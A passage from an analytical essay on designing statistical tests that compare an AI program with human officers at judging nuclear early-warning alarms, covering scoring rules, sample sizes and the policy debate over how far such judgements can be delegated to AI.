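
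The safest test cases are ones that can't be in the model's training data, such as unpublished alarms from military archives or launches that took place after the model's release. The stated training cutoff is a less reliable guide. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that gave the date of a meeting held that November after they told it that its knowledge ran to November, though the answer may have been a guess. The model also shouldn't have web access during the test. Officers also know about famous cases such as Petrov's, so results for any that remain should be reported separately for both the officers and the model.

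### Why accuracy fails

At the illustrative base rate of 0.1 per cent a year, a judge who always says "no attack" is right on 99.9997 per cent of days. Even if one case in 1,000 were an attack, as on the illustrative day of crisis, that judge would be right in 99.9 per cent of cases but miss every attack.

We learn more by scoring the stated probabilities. If p is the stated probability of an attack, the Brier score is (1 − p)² when there was an attack and p² when there wasn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(p) when there was an attack and −ln(1 − p) when there wasn't. Lower is better for both. The table shows the total scores of four invented judges over 1,000 cases, one of which is an attack. A judge says "attack" when p is above 50 per cent.

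| Stated probability of attack | Accuracy | Brier total | Logarithmic total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 99.9% | 1.000 | Infinite |
| Always 1% (the cautious judge) | 99.9% | 1.080 | 14.6 |
| Always 0.1% (the true rate) | 99.9% | 0.999 | 7.9 |
| 90% for the attack, 20% for 30 harmless cases, 0.01% for the rest | 100% | 1.210 | 6.9 |

The Brier score gives the worst score to the only judge who identified the attack, because missing the attack completely adds only 1 penalty point, while being mildly suspicious of 30 harmless launches adds 1.2. It also ranks the judge who always says zero above the cautious one. If the true rate is r, always saying p has an expected Brier score of r − 2rp + p², while always saying zero scores r. Always saying zero therefore scores better whenever p is more than twice the true rate, as Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ranking earthquake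 forecasts using proper scoring rules*.

Jewson (2004) concludes from similar examples in *The problem with the Brier score* that forecasters should stop using the score. That goes further than the examples justify, because a judge who states the true probability still gets the best Brier score on average. But the advantage may be tiny. In the table, knowing the true rate improves the total by only 0.001.

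The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for calling a real attack impossible. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) recommends it for rare events with serious consequences, and Serafini and colleagues think it may suit alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths. However, one infinite penalty makes a judge's total penalty infinite, however good their other forecasts were. Testers could avoid this by setting a lowest allowed probability, but the ranking might then depend on where they set it. For example, the worst penalty is 13.8 with a limit of one in a million and 20.7 with a limit of one in a billion.

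The logarithmic score also doesn't clearly show how well a judge can tell attacks from harmless events. The judge who said 0.1 per cent every time scored 7.9, not much worse than the 6.9 of the judge who picked out the attack. If the test had included no attack, the judge who always says zero would have ranked first on both scores.

### Three results to report

Testers should report discrimination, calibration and cost-weighted error separately, because a judge can do well on one and badly on another.

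The area under the ROC curve measures discrimination. It is 0.5 for the three judges who always gave the same number and 1 for the one who rated the attack above every harmless case. But the area also covers thresholds that would give a warning centre far too many false alarms, so testers should also report the share of attacks each judge catches at a strict false-alarm limit, such as one in 100 harmless cases.

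Testers check calibration by grouping cases given similar probabilities and counting how many were attacks. The judge who always said 0.1 per cent was perfectly calibrated but useless. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1 per cent chance of becoming pope. Exactly one succeeds, so the calibration is perfect, but a forecaster who named five front-runners would be more helpful.

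Weighting each error by the harm it would cause shows whether officers or a program would do less harm at a given base rate of attacks. Suppose officers miss 10 per cent of attacks and raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless cases, while a program misses 2 per cent and raises false alarms in 3 per cent. If half the test cases are attacks, the officers are wrong in 5.5 per cent of cases and the program in 2.5 per cent.

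Now suppose that one case in 1,000 is an attack and that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss. If a miss costs 1 unit, the officers' expected cost per case is

0.001 × 0.10 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 10 ≈ 0.10

and the program's is about 0.30. The program made fewer than half as many errors in the test but would do three times as much harm. It would be the better choice only if a miss were more than about 250 times as bad as a false alarm. Testers should therefore publish the result for several cost ratios and base rates, and let readers see where the ranking changes.

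### How many cases it takes

When two judges see the same cases, only those that one gets right and the other gets wrong can show which is better. McNemar's test uses just these disagreements. Suppose that, on 60 shared cases, only the officer errs on three and only the program errs on one. If they were equally good, each of the four disagreements would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as three to one, in either direction, is

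2 × (4 + 1) ÷ 16 = 0.625

so a result like this is entirely unsurprising for two equally good judges.

If two arms are equally reliable, the probability that all k of their disagreements favour the same arm is 2 × (½)^k. This is 0.0625 for five disagreements and 0.031 for six, so a result significant at the usual 5 per cent level needs at least six. With three arms, there are three pairs to compare. Dividing the 5 per cent limit by three is a simple way to keep the overall risk of a false finding below 5 per cent, and it raises the minimum to seven disagreements per pair.

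McNemar's test ignores the stated probabilities, but a permutation test can use them. Jensen and colleagues used one to compare models, shuffling the labels within each scenario 10,000 times to see how often chance produced a difference as large as the observed one. Testers could average the officers' scores on each case, and the program's scores across repeated runs, so that each case counts once however many people or runs judged it. They could then randomly swap the labels "officer" and "program" within cases.

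Small differences between low error rates take far more cases to detect. Suppose one judge errs in 1 case in 1,000 and another in 2 in 1,000, and testers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at 5 per cent significance. If the judges see separate sets of cases, the number each one needs is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) ÷ 0.001² ≈ 23,500

or about 47,000 independent cases in total. No officer could realistically judge half of them.

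Testing both judges on the same cases may reduce the number needed. If the better judge errs only on cases that the other also gets wrong, about 8,000 shared cases are enough, because nearly all the disagreements will favour the better judge. If their errors are unrelated, the comparison still needs about 23,000.

For officers, a smaller test with harder cases makes more sense. If one judge errs on 10 per cent of the cases and the other on 20 per cent, about 200 cases each should be enough to show the difference. The result would apply only to difficult warnings, so testers would need to know how common those are to estimate an overall error rate.

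### When the result is inconclusive

In the 60-case example, the officer's error rate was 3.3 percentage points higher than the program's, with a rough 95 per cent confidence interval from 3 points lower to 10 points higher. The program could be much better than the officer or somewhat worse, so a probability of 0.625 doesn't show that the two are equally good.

Serafini and colleagues treat "no preference" as a valid result when comparing forecasts. In one of their examples, two forecasts cover the same 10,000 places. One puts the chance of an earthquake in each place at 1 in 1,000, and the other puts it at 1 in 3,000. The test favours the higher forecast only if more than 12 places have an earthquake, and the lower one only if fewer than two do. Even if the higher forecast is exactly right, the test will usually be inconclusive, because the expected number of places with an earthquake is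 ten.

Testers should say beforehand what they will do in that case. They can plan a second round with a fixed number of new cases, or keep adding cases if they use a method that allows for repeated checks. They should also publish the smallest difference the test could reliably detect, as Arunkumar and colleagues did for their economic forecasts. Individual disagreements are worth studying whatever the totals, because even a single error can help engineers, for example by showing that the program trusted two sensors with the same fault.

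To show that a program is no worse than officers, testers first have to decide how much worse would still be acceptable. If the program and the officers both really err once in 1,000 cases, and the limit is one extra error in 1,000, each must judge about 16,000 separate cases for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the program is within the limit. Finding no significant difference in a small test isn't enough, because developers could then get a bad program approved by testing it on very few cases.

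### Who has to prove what

Governments will probably have to decide without a conclusive result, particularly about missed attacks, so their decision will depend on who bears the burden of proof.

One position is that AI must be shown to be better than people. The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) sets an even higher standard for trusting AI with nuclear decisions: it would have to be more capable than people and also extremely hard for an enemy to manipulate. There is also no nuclear war to train it on. The argument for such a standard is that the present arrangement has at least survived its known false alarms, while a new program may have undiscovered faults.

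The best objection to this standard is that nobody has held officers to it. Their record contains no real attacks either, and the false alarms we know about are a selective sample. If officers are worse, waiting for proof that could take tens of thousands of cases means accepting their extra mistakes. The standard may also be impossible to meet for missed attacks, because even a perfect result would apply only to simulated attacks.

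Others would accept a machine that is no worse than a person, since it may be faster and doesn't get tired. Jordan Schneider, host of ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, argues by analogy that he would choose a driverless Waymo over an average human driver every time, even though it may make some mistakes that a person wouldn't. He doesn't think AI is ready to make intelligence judgements in 2026, but he expects it to do much of that work better than people within five or ten years.

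The comparison with driverless cars is limited because they make real journeys and their crashes can be counted, whereas nuclear attacks are too rare to provide such a record. A program can match or beat officers on every simulated attack and still fail on the first real one, especially if the enemy has studied it. This is a strong objection to replacing officers, but a weaker one to a program that only adds a check, provided testers measure how using it changes officers' judgements.

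A third group would refuse to delegate the judgement to AI whatever the scores, partly for the sake of accountability. In the same discussion, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, calls the use of nuclear weapons "inherently a political decision" that a president has to make. His point concerns the response more than the assessment. But he also quotes the 2022 American nuclear policy review, which promised human involvement in every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about using nuclear weapons. "Informing" appears to cover threat assessment, which the later statement by Biden and Xi does not mention.

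But commanders can be accountable for choosing a program, testing it and setting its threshold. If the program would cause fewer mistaken wars, insisting on an officer means accepting more of them so that someone can take the blame. Defenders of the rule can answer that accountability also prevents mistakes, because people take more care when they know they will have to explain themselves. Researchers running the comparison could tell half the officers that they will have to defend their answers, then check whether that half is more accurate.

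The other reason for refusal is that copies of a program share every fault, a risk that an average error rate doesn't reveal. But officers also share training, assumptions and sensors. Soviet officers all learned that an American attack would be massive, so a small real attack might have fooled many of them at once. The three-arm test can measure part of the problem by counting how often two officers, two different programs, or an officer and a program get the same case wrong. If officers and the program rarely get the same cases wrong, that is a good reason to use both. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control who also took part in the ChinaTalk discussion, favours using both. He wants AI throughout early warning but thinks that removing people from the launch decision would add a lot of risk for little benefit.
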